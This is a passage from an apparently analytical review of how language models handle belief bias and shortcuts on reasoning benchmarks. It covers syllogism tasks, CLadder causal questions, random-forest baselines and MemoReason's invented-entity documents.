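| 9th | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 12th | 97.91 | 0.02 | 95.81 |
| 13th | 99.48 | 1.06 | 57.68 |
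| 19th | 95.29 | 3.21 | 39.08 |

On the 191-question test, the 12th system made four mistakes and the 13th made one. The 12th scored 38 points higher because its mistakes fell almost evenly across the four groups. A single mistake has to fall in one group, so it always looks like bias.

Muhamad and colleagues got their perfect score in the same way as Fu and colleagues, with a lookup table of valid forms. The method relies on there being only four types of statement:

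- A: all S are P
- E: no S are P
- I: some S are P
- O: some S are not P

The conclusion of a syllogism has a subject, S, and a predicate, P. The "middle" term, M, appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. The "mood", such as AAA, gives the types of the premise containing P, the premise containing S, and the conclusion, in that order. The "figure" is the order of the terms in the premises. The 64 moods (4 × 4 × 4) and four figures give 256 forms. Only 24 are valid, even on the traditional assumption that every category has members.

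| Figure | Premise with P | Premise with S | Valid moods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M, P | S, M | AAA, EAE, AII, EIO, AAI, EAO |
| 2 | P, M | S, M | EAE, AEE, EIO, AOO, EAO, AEO |
| 3 | M, P | M, S | AAI, IAI, AII, EAO, OAO, EIO |
| 4 | P, M | M, S | AAI, AEE, IAI, EAO, EIO, AEO |

In the argument about whales, M is mammals, and the form is AAA in figure 1, which is in the table. In the argument about roses, M is things that need water, so the form is AAA in figure 2. The program rejects this argument because that form is not in the table.

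Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash replace the terms of each argument with the letters A, B and C, and a short program then judged the rewritten arguments. As with the solver systems described earlier, a perfect score shows that the language model can find the form of these short arguments but doesn't show that it can reason from that form. When Gemini judged the arguments directly, its accuracy was 98.43% and its combined score was 45.74. The program more than doubled the combined score by correcting a handful of answers.

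Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, got perfect scores on the first three subtasks without a table. They trained small networks to label arguments, using artificial syllogisms that covered all 256 forms. For the first subtask they used 23,524 examples, some with gibberish terms, and even their simplest version made no mistakes. A network trained this way could learn the equivalent of the table. Small models don't always do so well. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a best score of 27.80 for models trained on a mix of ordinary language and logical notation.

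Shaikh and colleagues credit the gibberish with much of their success in other languages, but their evidence is weak. In one comparison, adding gibberish raised accuracy from 98.44% to 99.48%, a difference of about two questions. In another, it lowered accuracy from 99.48% to 98.96%, a difference of about one question.

Some of the competition's labels are also doubtful. One item has the premises that no bikes are cars and all bikes are vehicles, and the conclusion that some vehicles are bikes. The organisers labelled it invalid, and Muhamad and colleagues attribute Gemini's answer of "valid" to plausibility. On the table's assumption that bikes exist, the second premise alone guarantees the conclusion, so Gemini's answer was logically correct. The argument is missing from the table only because "bikes" appears in both premises and the conclusion, whereas a proper middle term appears only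 in the premises.

Kartáč and colleagues found more cases like this when they reviewed their own system's mistakes. Of 21 on the training data, they attribute ten to wrong labels, nine to differences between Aristotelian and modern logic, and only two to clear errors by the system. The wrong labels seem to be gone from the test data, but six of the system's ten mistakes there came from these differences in logic. A perfect score that depends on such items partly measures agreement with the organisers' conventions.

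Translation exposed another limit of the table. One valid English item mentions dogs, canines and poodles, but in the French version both "dog" and "canine" became "chien". The second premise became "every chien is a chien", and the conclusion repeated the first premise. The argument was still valid, but the program rejected it because it found only two terms.

### Keeping form and content apart inside a model

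An argument translated into logical notation keeps its content if the notation keeps the original words. Kartáč and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion weights. It judged 84.17% of syllogisms correctly in ordinary English, with a content effect of 14.67. When they gave it the same arguments as formulas, with predicates such as "electronicdevice", its accuracy fell to 79.22% and its content effect rose to 20.21. When they passed the formulas to a theorem prover instead, accuracy was 95.83% and the content effect was 2.28.

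*Thinking in Schemas* (Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) presents Boethius, a method in which the language model does the whole task in two steps. A "schema module" works out the logical form from the structure of the premises, then an "instantiation module" applies that form to the argument and judges whether it is valid. Large models can follow the procedure from examples in the prompt, while smaller ones need training on worked solutions. In both cases, Ranaldi and colleagues report higher accuracy than existing approaches and a much smaller content effect.

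The main advantage of Boethius is that a reader can inspect the form the model found and tell whether a wrong answer came from misreading the argument or from misjudging the form. But it offers less protection against the influence of belief than a lookup table does. The model has the original words in its input both when it extracts the form and when it applies it, so belief could still influence either step.

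### When content should override form

Suppose we hear that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that she isn't in Sweden. The rule "P or Q; not Q; therefore P" implies that Anne is in Stockholm. Hardly anyone would draw that conclusion, because Stockholm is in Sweden. *RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025) introduces a dataset of 25,600 items to test whether language models draw such conclusions.

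Half the items are "rulebreakers" like this one. The other half change one name, such as Sweden to Germany, so that the conclusion makes sense. A second type uses conditionals. From "If Anne plays some kind of brass instrument, she doesn't play the trumpet" and "Anne plays the trumpet", it concludes that Anne doesn't play any brass instrument. A model gets credit for a pair only if it rejects the rulebreaker and accepts its partner. Random guessing would score 25%, and always accepting the conclusion would score 0%.

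Chan and colleagues tested seven models. The best, Llama 3 8B, got 60.9% of pairs right, while GPT-4o got less than 21% and Gemma 2 27B got 7.1%. GPT-4o and Gemma accepted every sensible conclusion, but they also accepted most of the absurd ones because they applied the rules consistently. An anti-sense test rewards that consistency.

Ignorance of geography doesn't explain this, because the researchers had asked each model to complete sentences such as "Stockholm is in" and dropped the 20 cities that any model got wrong. The models' knowledge did have some influence. All six models whose probabilities the researchers could examine were less confident, on average, when they accepted a rulebreaker than when they accepted a sensible conclusion. For Llama 3 8B, the averages were 77% and 90%.

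It is debatable whether accepting a rulebreaker is a mistake. If we add the fact that Stockholm is in Sweden, the premises about Anne contradict each other, and in classical logic every conclusion follows from a contradiction. In some prompts, the question was whether the premises "entail" the conclusion, and a logician could defend answering yes. But a person who heard these statements in conversation would suspect a mistake and ask where Anne really was. Chan and colleagues count that as the right response and warn that training models to follow formal rules could make them worse at responding this way.

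In both the whale argument and the Stockholm argument, the premises conflict with what a model knows, but following the rule counts as a success on one test and a failure on the other. Nonsense names would remove the conflict. If Anne is in either Dax or Zup, and she isn't in Zup, anyone who has never heard of these places will conclude that she is in Dax. Psychologists have found that people are also more likely to follow the rule to a conclusion that contradicts the facts when the names are real but unfamiliar.

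## Causal questions: equal scores without proof of causal reasoning

CLadder, a test released in 2023, consists of yes-or-no questions about causes and effects, most of which require some arithmetic. Language models score almost the same on its commonsense, anti-sense and nonsense versions, which suggests that they work from what the question states. These scores don't prove that the models reason about causes, because a simple statistical program that does no causal reasoning can also answer most of the questions.

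A program generates CLadder's questions. It picks a causal graph (another name for a causal diagram), one of ten question types and a set of probabilities, calculates the answer, and uses templates to turn everything into English. CLadder is named after computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals.

### An alarm clock on three rungs

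One CLadder question, printed by Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, is about a couple and their alarm clock. The husband's setting the alarm affects whether his wife sets it, and both affect whether it rings. She sets it 74% of the time when he doesn't and 24% of the time when he does. The chance that it rings is:

| | Wife doesn't set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set it | 8% | 54% |
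| Husband sets it | 41% | 86% |

An association question is about whether two events tend to occur together, such as whether the alarm is more likely to ring on days when the husband sets it. It is, because the chance of ringing is 0.76 × 41% + 0.24 × 86% = 51.8% on those days and 0.26 × 8% + 0.74 × 54% = 42.0% on other days.

An intervention question is about what would happen if someone made the husband set the alarm, which Pearl writes as do(husband sets alarm). Nothing else in this graph affects whether the husband sets the alarm, so the two percentages are the same as before.

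An association can differ from a causal effect when something affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose that a drug raises the recovery rate from 80% to 90% among mildly ill patients and from 30% to 40% among severely ill ones. If 80% of the patients who take it are severely ill, compared with 20% of those who don't, then 50% of the patients who take it recover and 70% of those who don't. Patients who take the drug recover less often, but giving it to everyone would help. Severity is a "confounder", and a correct answer has to adjust for it.

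The question that Xu, Lawrence and colleagues print is a counterfactual one: ignoring any effect through the wife, does the husband's setting the alarm make it more likely to ring? To answer, we have to imagine that he sets it while she behaves as she would if he hadn't. The effect is then

0.26 × (41 − 8) + 0.74 × (86 − 54) = 32.3 percentage points,

so the answer is yes. The effect through the wife alone goes the other way. If the husband still didn't set the alarm but she set it only 24% of the time, the chance of ringing would fall by 0.5 × (54 − 8) = 23 points.

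### Almost no gap between the versions

CLadder's commonsense questions use ordinary variables, such as smoking and cancer. The anti-sense version swaps one variable for an unrelated one, and the nonsense version replaces every variable with an invented word, as in "zory affects gwet". Vamosi and Forkert tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller model trained on the full R1's output), on all 10,112 questions. They also reprint GPT-4's scores from the original CLadder study. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

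| Model | Commonsense | Nonsense | Anti-sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.3 | 63.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4, guided through the causal steps | 69.3 | 71.6 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 83.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, after debate | 89.5 | 87.9 | 91.2 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, after debate | 87.8 | 86.9 | 87.7 |

In the debates, one model answered and the other looked for mistakes. If they disagreed, they argued for up to two more rounds. This helped both models, especially on counterfactual questions, where Qwen's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 80.4% and DeepSeek's from 67.9% to 80.0%.

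No score in the table falls by more than 1.9 points from the commonsense version to either of the others, whereas GPT-4o's score fell by 18 points on the anti-sense version of PrOntoQA. If the three versions are about the same size, each gap has a margin of error of roughly 2 points, so most of the gaps could be due to sampling error. GPT-4's small gap is weak evidence of reasoning because its accuracy was not far above chance. But Qwen was right about 84% of the time, and it did nearly as well with nonsense words like "zory" and "gwet" as with "smoking" and "cancer". These results make it look as if Qwen inferred its answers from the premises.

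Two things besides shortcuts could explain the equal scores. Vamosi and Forkert's prompt warned the models that an answer "may sometimes go against your commonsense intuition", which may have narrowed the gap. Belief may also be a poor guide to the answers in the commonsense set. CLadder's ordinary questions come in an "easy" collection and a "hard" one in which the effects run in the opposite direction. If the 10,112 questions draw on both, a model that followed its beliefs would be wrong about as often as right even with ordinary variables, so strange variables would not lower its score.

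An average over all the questions could also hide a gap on one rung. *Caliper* (2026) describes a way to look for one by calculating the effect of rewording for each rung separately, using 500 commonsense questions per rung. It keeps the nonsense questions as a check, because they have no familiar words to remove. If rewording them also lowered accuracy, the rewording would be doing something other than removing meaning.

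### A random forest that gets 87%

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, reported that the generator's questions contain patterns that reveal many of the answers. They generated 9,866 new questions with ordinary variables and trained a random forest on them, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees, each of which sorts items by a series of simple tests. The model was not given the causal graph or the names of the variables. Its inputs included the question's length, the number of probabilities, whether the first probability was larger than the second, and whether words like "increase" and "not" appeared. It correctly answered 87% of the questions held back from training.

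The table compares it with three OpenAI models that wrote out their reasoning first. It shows five of the ten question types.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect (would doing X raise the chance of Y?) | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Effect on the treated (the same, for those who had X) | 99.0 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 58.6 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
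| Natural direct effect (as in the alarm question) | 81.2 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

Many treatment-effect questions give the chance of Y without X, then the chance of Y with X, and ask whether doing X would increase or decrease it. Comparing the two numbers and checking for the word "increase" or "decrease" answers nearly all of them. This shortcut, as Clarke and colleagues call it, is also the correct calculation when there is no confounder, as in the alarm clock example. It is a mistake only in cases like the drug example, where severity makes the simple comparison misleading. The first two numbers were enough even in questions that gave up to seven, so CLadder apparently has few cases where a naive comparison and a proper adjustment lead to different answers. That makes it a weak test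 of whether a model knows when to adjust.

The collider questions are worse. In one that Vamosi and Forkert print, talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions, and among admitted students the correlation between talent and hard work is −0.66. The question is whether talent affects being hard-working. The correct answer is no, because an admitted student with less talent probably worked harder, so selecting admitted students creates the correlation. This is a real statistical trap, but when Clarke and colleagues read the generator's code, they found that it sets the answer without using the correlation or the graph. The answer is always no if the question is whether X affects Y, and always yes if the question is whether X does not affect Y.

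Like the trick of counting premises, these patterns still work after renaming. For example, the answer to a collider question about zory and gwet is still no. A model that relied on them would therefore be equally accurate on the original and renamed questions. The same applies to models fine-tuned on CLadder questions with letters in place of events, as in Gui and Ji's training method.

### An earlier search for shortcuts

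An earlier study had been more reassuring. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, looked for shortcuts in 19 tests, including CLadder. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answers, mostly from the words and pairs of words in each question, and measured success with Cohen's κ:

κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance)/(1 − accuracy expected by chance)

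A κ of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect. Nine of the 19 tests had a κ above 0.2, which for a balanced yes-or-no test means more than 60% accuracy. Clarke and colleagues cite the study as finding that CLadder was among the tests least open to shortcuts. Their own random forest reached 87% accuracy, which would be a κ of about 0.74.

The two results are compatible because the classifiers could use different information. Pacchiardi and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up a fixed weight for each word or pair of words. In the treatment-effect questions, the answer is yes if the question contains "increase" and the second number is larger, or contains "decrease" and the second number is smaller. Neither word favours yes or no by itself, so neither gets a useful weight, and word counts don't show which number is larger. Clarke and colleagues used a random forest,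 which can combine the two facts, and included the comparison of the numbers in its input. Pacchiardi and colleagues had warned that single words and pairs were only a narrow selection of the possible cues.

### Whether language models use the same patterns

The random forest scored 87% without causal reasoning, but a language model with a similar score may have reached it in another way. The scores for separate question types suggest that the reasoning models reached theirs differently, at least in part.

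The random forest did no better than chance on deterministic counterfactuals, in which causes fix their effects with no randomness. GPT-5.5 got 94% of these right, so it can't have relied on the cues the random forest used there. By contrast, the fixed answers to collider questions are about the easiest thing in CLadder to learn, yet GPT-5.2 got only 58.6% of them right and GPT-5.6 Sol 69.7%. A model that had learned the generator's patterns should have done much better.

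Writing out the reasoning also raised scores a lot. GPT-5.5 scored 81.4% without it and 94.7% with it, and GPT-5.2 went from 76.3% to 91.7%. On questions about overall probabilities, which require a weighted average, GPT-5.2 went from 74.9% to 99.1%. We would expect this if the models were doing the arithmetic, though a model could also use written steps to apply a shortcut more carefully.

GPT-5.5 scored 94.2% on the easy collection and 94.5% on the hard one. Clarke and colleagues point out that knowing which story a question comes from is often enough to predict the answer. But the hard collection reverses the direction of the effects, so a model that remembered only the stories would do badly on one collection or the other. GPT-5.5 also scored 94.1% on nonsense questions and 95.2% on anti-sense ones. Vamosi and Forkert cite a human score of 94.8%, from three trained graduate students who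 answered 100 questions.

### Deleting what a reasoner should need

Clarke and colleagues also tested whether models needed all the information in the questions. Removing the causal graph, the background conditions or both lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Clarke and colleagues argue that the questions have no unique answer without this information, so a model reasoning about causes should have done much worse.

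Strictly speaking, they are right, since without a graph there could always be a hidden confounder. But a reader who knows the subject can often reconstruct the graph from the rest of the question. The alarm question describes how the wife's behaviour depends on the husband's and how the ringing depends on both, and it refers to an effect "through wife". The variables were also ordinary, so a model could supply missing causal links from what it learned in training. Deleting the graph from nonsense questions would have ruled out that second explanation, but Clarke and colleagues report no such experiment.

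They then deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them, and expected accuracy to fall to 50%. The models stayed 11 to 21 points above that. But a good reasoner can still beat chance when one number is missing. Suppose a question compares two probabilities and only one of them, p, is left. If the missing one is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, it is smaller than p with probability p. The best guess is therefore right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and the average over all values of p is 75%. If p is 86%, for example, the best guess is that the missing number is lower.

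Some questions still have a definite answer when all the numbers are removed. The answer to a collider question doesn't depend on its correlation. Questions about which variables to adjust for (the "backdoor adjustment" type) may contain no numbers, as in one where demand affects both supply and price. Deterministic counterfactuals shouldn't need probabilities either. These three types make up 1,466 of the 9,866 questions, or about 15%. A model that got all of them right and guessed on the rest would score 57.4%.

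That leaves part of the result unexplained. The graph alone fixes the answers to some other questions, because it contains no path from the supposed cause to the effect, but Clarke and colleagues don't say how many. A model could also guess from general knowledge that smoking raises the risk of cancer, without reasoning from the premises or using a pattern learned from CLadder. The nonsense set would again help separate these explanations, because general knowledge doesn't cover whether zory raises the chance of gwet.

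Smaller deletions give the clearest sign of fragility. Clarke and colleagues took questions about overall probabilities, removed one token at a time, and ran each altered version 100 times on GPT-5.2. It always answered one question correctly until they removed "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question about other variables, its accuracy started at 8%, and deleting any of several unimportant tokens raised it to nearly 100%. A sound method of calculation would not produce these results. But GPT-5.2 gets 99.1% of such questions right when it writes out its reasoning, which suggests that it didn't write it out when it scored 8%. If so, the experiment tested its quick answers and not its reasoning.

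Xu, Lawrence and colleagues instead appended a sentence to each question, revising one of its probabilities. The accuracy of the best Phi, Llama and GPT models they tested fell by about 20%. In the alarm question, the chance of ringing when neither partner sets the alarm changes from 8% to 25%. This reduces the husband's direct effect from 32.3 points to 27.8, but the answer is still yes, so a model that ignored the new sentence would get this question right. The revised questions need an extra step as well as more flexibility, and the models had to reply with only "yes" or "no", so we can't tell which of these caused the fall in accuracy.

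### Chance scores on CounterBench

If models can reason about causes, they should also do well on a similar test that other people wrote. For this test, Clarke and colleagues chose CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names.

| System | Accuracy on CounterBench |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6–52.2% |
| Four open models | 50.4–50.8% |
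| The same four, fine-tuned | 59.2–71.5% |
| Random forest | 79.1% |

Clarke and colleagues conclude that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to other tests. But the OpenAI models' scores on CounterBench are so uniform that they may have another cause. GPT-3.5 gets 55.5% on CLadder and GPT-5.6 Sol gets 93.5% with reasoning, yet both are at chance on CounterBench. Reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5, which scored 51.9% without it and 50.3% with it. When models of such different ability all score at chance, the prompt, the answer key and the way the program reads the answers are worth checking.

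CounterBench also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 struggled with its questions. But a method that takes a model through the counterfactual analysis systematically reached 93% accuracy, nearly 20% better than other ways of prompting Gemini 1.5 Flash. So language models much older than GPT-5.5 can solve these problems with the right guidance. Clarke and colleagues used a "one-word prompt" for the OpenAI models, which presumably asked for a one-word answer. This could explain the low scores of models that didn't reason first, but a reasoning model can work through a problem before answering.

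CounterBench may also be harder for reasons that have little to do with causal reasoning. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) classifies it as requiring longer chains of reasoning than CLadder, and notes that neither test evaluates the reasoning process. Reading what GPT-5.5 wrote before its wrong answers would probably show more about why it got them wrong than another set of scores would.

The random forest's 79.1% is also puzzling, because the same kind of forest was at chance on CLadder's own deterministic counterfactuals. Clarke and colleagues describe the result as "transfer", which implies that they trained the forest on CLadder, but they don't say so. If it learned from CLadder alone, CLadder and CounterBench must share surface patterns, which would make CounterBench a poor test of reasoning without shortcuts.

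### Contamination as an inference

Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation for high scores on CLadder is that models were trained on its questions and learned the patterns. This is plausible, since people have copied the questions into many public repositories and more than 20 other studies have used them. Accuracy has also risen steadily in models released since 2023. Clarke and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked for it. Vamosi and Forkert also acknowledge that their two models may have been trained on the test.

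New questions from the same generator don't solve this problem, because a model can learn patterns the generator repeats without memorising any particular question. To show how easily this happens, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models that had probably not seen CLadder. Their accuracy rose from between 52.1% and 63.9% to above 80% for all four after 2,000 examples, and above 94% after 16,000. The smallest model, with three billion weights, improved about as fast as one with 32 billion, which suggests that the models were learning something simple.

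This doesn't show that the OpenAI models learned the same way, since outsiders can't inspect their training data. Models have also improved at arithmetic and logic since 2023, which would produce the same upward trend. One of the four open models, OLMo-3.1-32B, got 97.3% of the treatment-effect questions right before any fine-tuning, so a model can compare two numbers without having seen CLadder.

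The CounterBench scores count against the contamination explanation. Fine-tuning on CLadder raised the open models' CounterBench scores by 9 to 21 points. If GPT-5.5 had learned from CLadder in the same way, it should also have scored above chance on CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the leading models don't seem to rely on the features that carried over for the fine-tuned models and the random forest.

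### Private generators and simple baselines

Clarke and colleagues suggest three remedies. Designers could build a generator realistic enough that any pattern in its questions also holds outside the test, but Clarke and colleagues doubt this is possible without using real systems to produce the data. Designers could instead keep both the generator and its questions private, as the organisers of some causal inference competitions have done. Failing that, researchers should train a simple model on the public questions and report its score next to the language model's.

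The last remedy is easy to apply and would have changed how people read the earlier results. Qwen3-32B's 84% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but a random forest scored 87%. The two scores can't be ranked directly, because they come from different sets of questions and the forest had training examples that Qwen may not have had. Still, the forest's result shows that Qwen's score alone is weak evidence of causal reasoning. The comparison is more useful when made separately for each question type, since a language model's 94% on deterministic counterfactuals is much stronger evidence when the simple model gets 49%.

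The drawback of keeping a generator private is that outsiders can't check it for mistakes. Clarke and colleagues discovered the fixed collider answers by reading CLadder's public code. Xu, Lawrence and colleagues translated 8,365 of CLadder's questions into short programs and found 60 whose calculated result disagreed with the official answer, because either CLadder or their translation was wrong.

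## Reading documents about invented people and places

The puzzles in the earlier tests are a few sentences long, whereas a Wikipedia article contains dozens of names, dates and quantities, and its subject usually appears many times in a language model's training data. Changing the names and numbers shows whether a model reads a document equally well when the people and places in it were not in its training data. In the most careful study of this kind, all nine models did worse on the invented versions, but their wrong answers rarely matched the facts in the original article.

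### Conclusions a model already believes

Earlier, smaller models also had this weakness. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021), three kinds of reading model made more mistakes on five datasets when the names in the passages changed.

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in the larger models LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They showed each model two sentences and asked whether the second follows from the first. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

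In one experiment, the researchers replaced the verb phrase in the first sentence with a random one, such as "resided in". The conclusion about Bush is still true, but it no longer follows from the first sentence. They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true. The models wrongly labelled a conclusion as following about twice as often when they had labelled it true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). This is the same belief bias as in the syllogism experiments, but with facts about particular people and places.

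In another experiment, they kept the verbs and changed the names. For example, "India exports rice" follows from "India exports tons of rice", just as "Helsinki exports Granny Smiths" follows from "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smiths". The table shows GPT-3.5's results as percentages.

| Names | Valid conclusions accepted | Accepted conclusions that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3 | 62.4 |
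| Placeholders such as "location X" | 75.7 | 65.1 |
| Rare real names | 66.5 | 65.5 |
| Common real names | 55.3 | 68.8 |

McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names as "indices" to look up statements they have memorised. Common names hurt performance more than rare ones, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole problem. A famous name may cause a model to retrieve many facts that don't support the new sentence.

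The first column overstates the loss. For each valid inference, the dataset includes its reverse as an invalid one, so about half the right answers should be "yes". On that assumption, GPT-3.5 accepted about 56% of the invalid conclusions with the original names and 25% with common names, and its overall accuracy fell only from about 68% to 65%. The common names mainly made it answer "yes" less often. PaLM's accuracy fell more, from about 74% to 65%.

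Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, found the same bias in newer models, including a small one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When the first sentence was random, that model's false acceptance rate was 26 points higher for conclusions it believed than for others. Prompting it to reason in steps reduced the difference to 15 points, and fine-tuning it on counterfactual examples reduced it to under 8. In one such example, the premise that Steve Jobs was assassinated in London entails that he died there. Like Gui and Ji's random letters, these examples break the link between familiar content and the right answer, but they keep real names.

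### How MemoReason rewrites an article

The MemoReason test, by Tighidet and colleagues, has 100 documents on well-known subjects such as Toyota and the Apollo programme, most of them introductions to Wikipedia articles. Each document has 12 questions and ten fictitious versions, which makes 1,200 original questions and 12,000 rewritten ones.

One of the documents is recognisably the introduction to the article on France. France was liberated in 1944, and Charles de Gaulle founded the Fifth Republic in 1958. In one rewritten version, Velanthor is liberated in 1938, and Tarvien Molquesp forms the Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. One question is how many years passed between the two events. The answer changes from 14 to 11, but the method is still to subtract the first year from the second.

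Each document has its own rules for choosing new values. If an article reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the three new numbers must also add up. Events stay in order, and a year stays inside any century that the text gives for it. The name of an invented country must match the adjective for its people. New numbers stay fairly close to the old ones to avoid impossible values, such as a person living to 800. The researchers searched the web to check that the new names didn't already exist, and they toned down phrases like "the greatest sprinter", which could identify the real person. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and 15 people then checked them, changing almost half of the questions and answers.

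The questions on each document cover four skills: finding a stated fact, arithmetic, reasoning about time, and other kinds of inference. Each skill has one question whose answer changes in the rewritten versions, one whose answer stays the same, and one that can't be answered from the document. The prompt tells the model to use only the document and to say so if it can't determine the answer.

### Nine models on real and invented documents

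In this table, "reasoning" covers every skill except finding a stated fact. The last two columns include only questions whose answers changed. All figures are percentages except the fall, which is in percentage points.

| Model | All questions, real | All questions, invented | Fall on reasoning questions | Wrong reasoning answers that repeat the original fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
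| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1 | 86.3 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | 7.8 | 2.5 |

Every drop in the fourth column is statistically significant. The largest drop for any one model and skill was 15.7 points, for OLMo 3 7B Instruct on the "other inference" questions, although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 6.5 to 24.8.

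The gaps over all questions are smaller because they include questions that the rewriting barely affected. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse. On unanswerable reasoning questions, Gemma and OLMo Instruct improved by 2.3 and 4.2 points. When the subject is real, a model may fill in the missing fact from memory instead of declining to answer, but it has no memory of an invented subject to draw on.

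Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, was the most accurate of the nine models, but rewriting the documents still multiplied its error rate by almost 1.8. On the reasoning questions with changed answers, the published figures imply that it got about 9 of 300 (3%) wrong in the original documents and about 325 of 3,000 (11%) wrong in the invented ones.

The scores of strong and weak models fell by similar amounts, which is a little suspicious. A mistake in the formula for an answer can go unnoticed until the answer has to change, and then every model that reads the document correctly is marked wrong. At least two people reviewed each template, and a later audit found and corrected 15 faulty questions, about 1.4% of the total. The remaining mistakes would have to be several times as common as the ones the audit found to explain the whole fall, but they could explain some of it.

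Some of the loss also has little to do with reasoning. When a question only asked for a fact stated in the document, and that fact had changed, all nine models did worse, six of them significantly. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points on these questions, the same as on reasoning questions.

### Wrong answers that don't come from the original

A model that recalls a stored answer instead of reasoning should answer that 14 years passed in Velanthor, because that is the answer for France. Tighidet and colleagues therefore counted how many wrong answers on the invented documents matched the answers for the original documents. On reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% did. For example, OLMo 3 7B Instruct got the Velanthor question wrong by answering 9, not 14.

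For Claude, 2% of 325 wrong answers is six or seven. It made about 235 more mistakes on the invented documents than it would have at its error rate on the real ones, so copying explains almost none of the increase.

The researchers also made anti-sense documents, which keep the real names and change only the numbers and dates, so France might gain its freedom in 1938. They added these because an invented name like "Velanthor" may give a model no reason to think of France. The four models tested on these documents could easily have recalled the true dates, but only 2.0% to 3.2% of their wrong reasoning answers matched the originals.

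This result also counts against the idea that a model usually works from the document but falls back on a remembered answer when that fails. Falling back on memory would raise its score on real documents without producing any copied answers about Velanthor. But in the versions with real names and altered dates, it would produce the old answer, so copying should be common. It wasn't, although a model might notice that its memory conflicts with the document and ignore the memory.

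The test can't detect when a model recalls only some of the facts it needs. If a model took 1944 for the liberation from its training data and 1949 for the new government from the document, it would answer 5, which matches neither version and looks like an arithmetic error.

Researchers have to check a model's steps to find mistakes like this. In *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on altered Wikipedia tables, passages and networks of facts. In one example, the table makes London the capital of France and the passage puts London in the USA. Each question requires a chain of such facts. GPT-5 gave the right final answer 76.8% of the time, but its chains matched the reference only 52.5% of the time. For o3, the figures were about 85% and 80%. Wrong steps don't necessarily come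 from memory, and the study had no unaltered version for comparison. But the results show that a model can make a mistake in its reasoning and still give the right final answer.

### Documents that are partly true

Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and values with invented ones, from 10% to 90%. Claude's accuracy fell from 95.7% on the real documents to 91.9% with 80% replaced, then rose to 92.3% when all were replaced. Five of the other six models tested this way showed a similar pattern, with their lowest accuracy at 50% or 80% replacement. OLMo 3 7B Instruct's accuracy levelled off instead of rising again.

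A partly altered document could well be the hardest kind, because it contains false statements about people the model learned about in training, whereas a wholly invented one contains little that could conflict with what the model learned. This would also fit the finding by McKenna and colleagues that common names did more harm than rare ones. But the recoveries were only 0.4 to 0.9 points, and none was shown to be statistically significant.

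Other researchers study such contradictions directly, under the name "context-memory conflict". Their results depend heavily on how the false document is written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier experiments. In the 2021 experiment, researchers substituted names in a passage, and the models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time. In the 2024 experiment, the models read fluent passages written to support a false answer, and followed them 96% of the time. So tests that use awkward substitutions may overstate how often a model would keep its memorised answer when given a well-written document.

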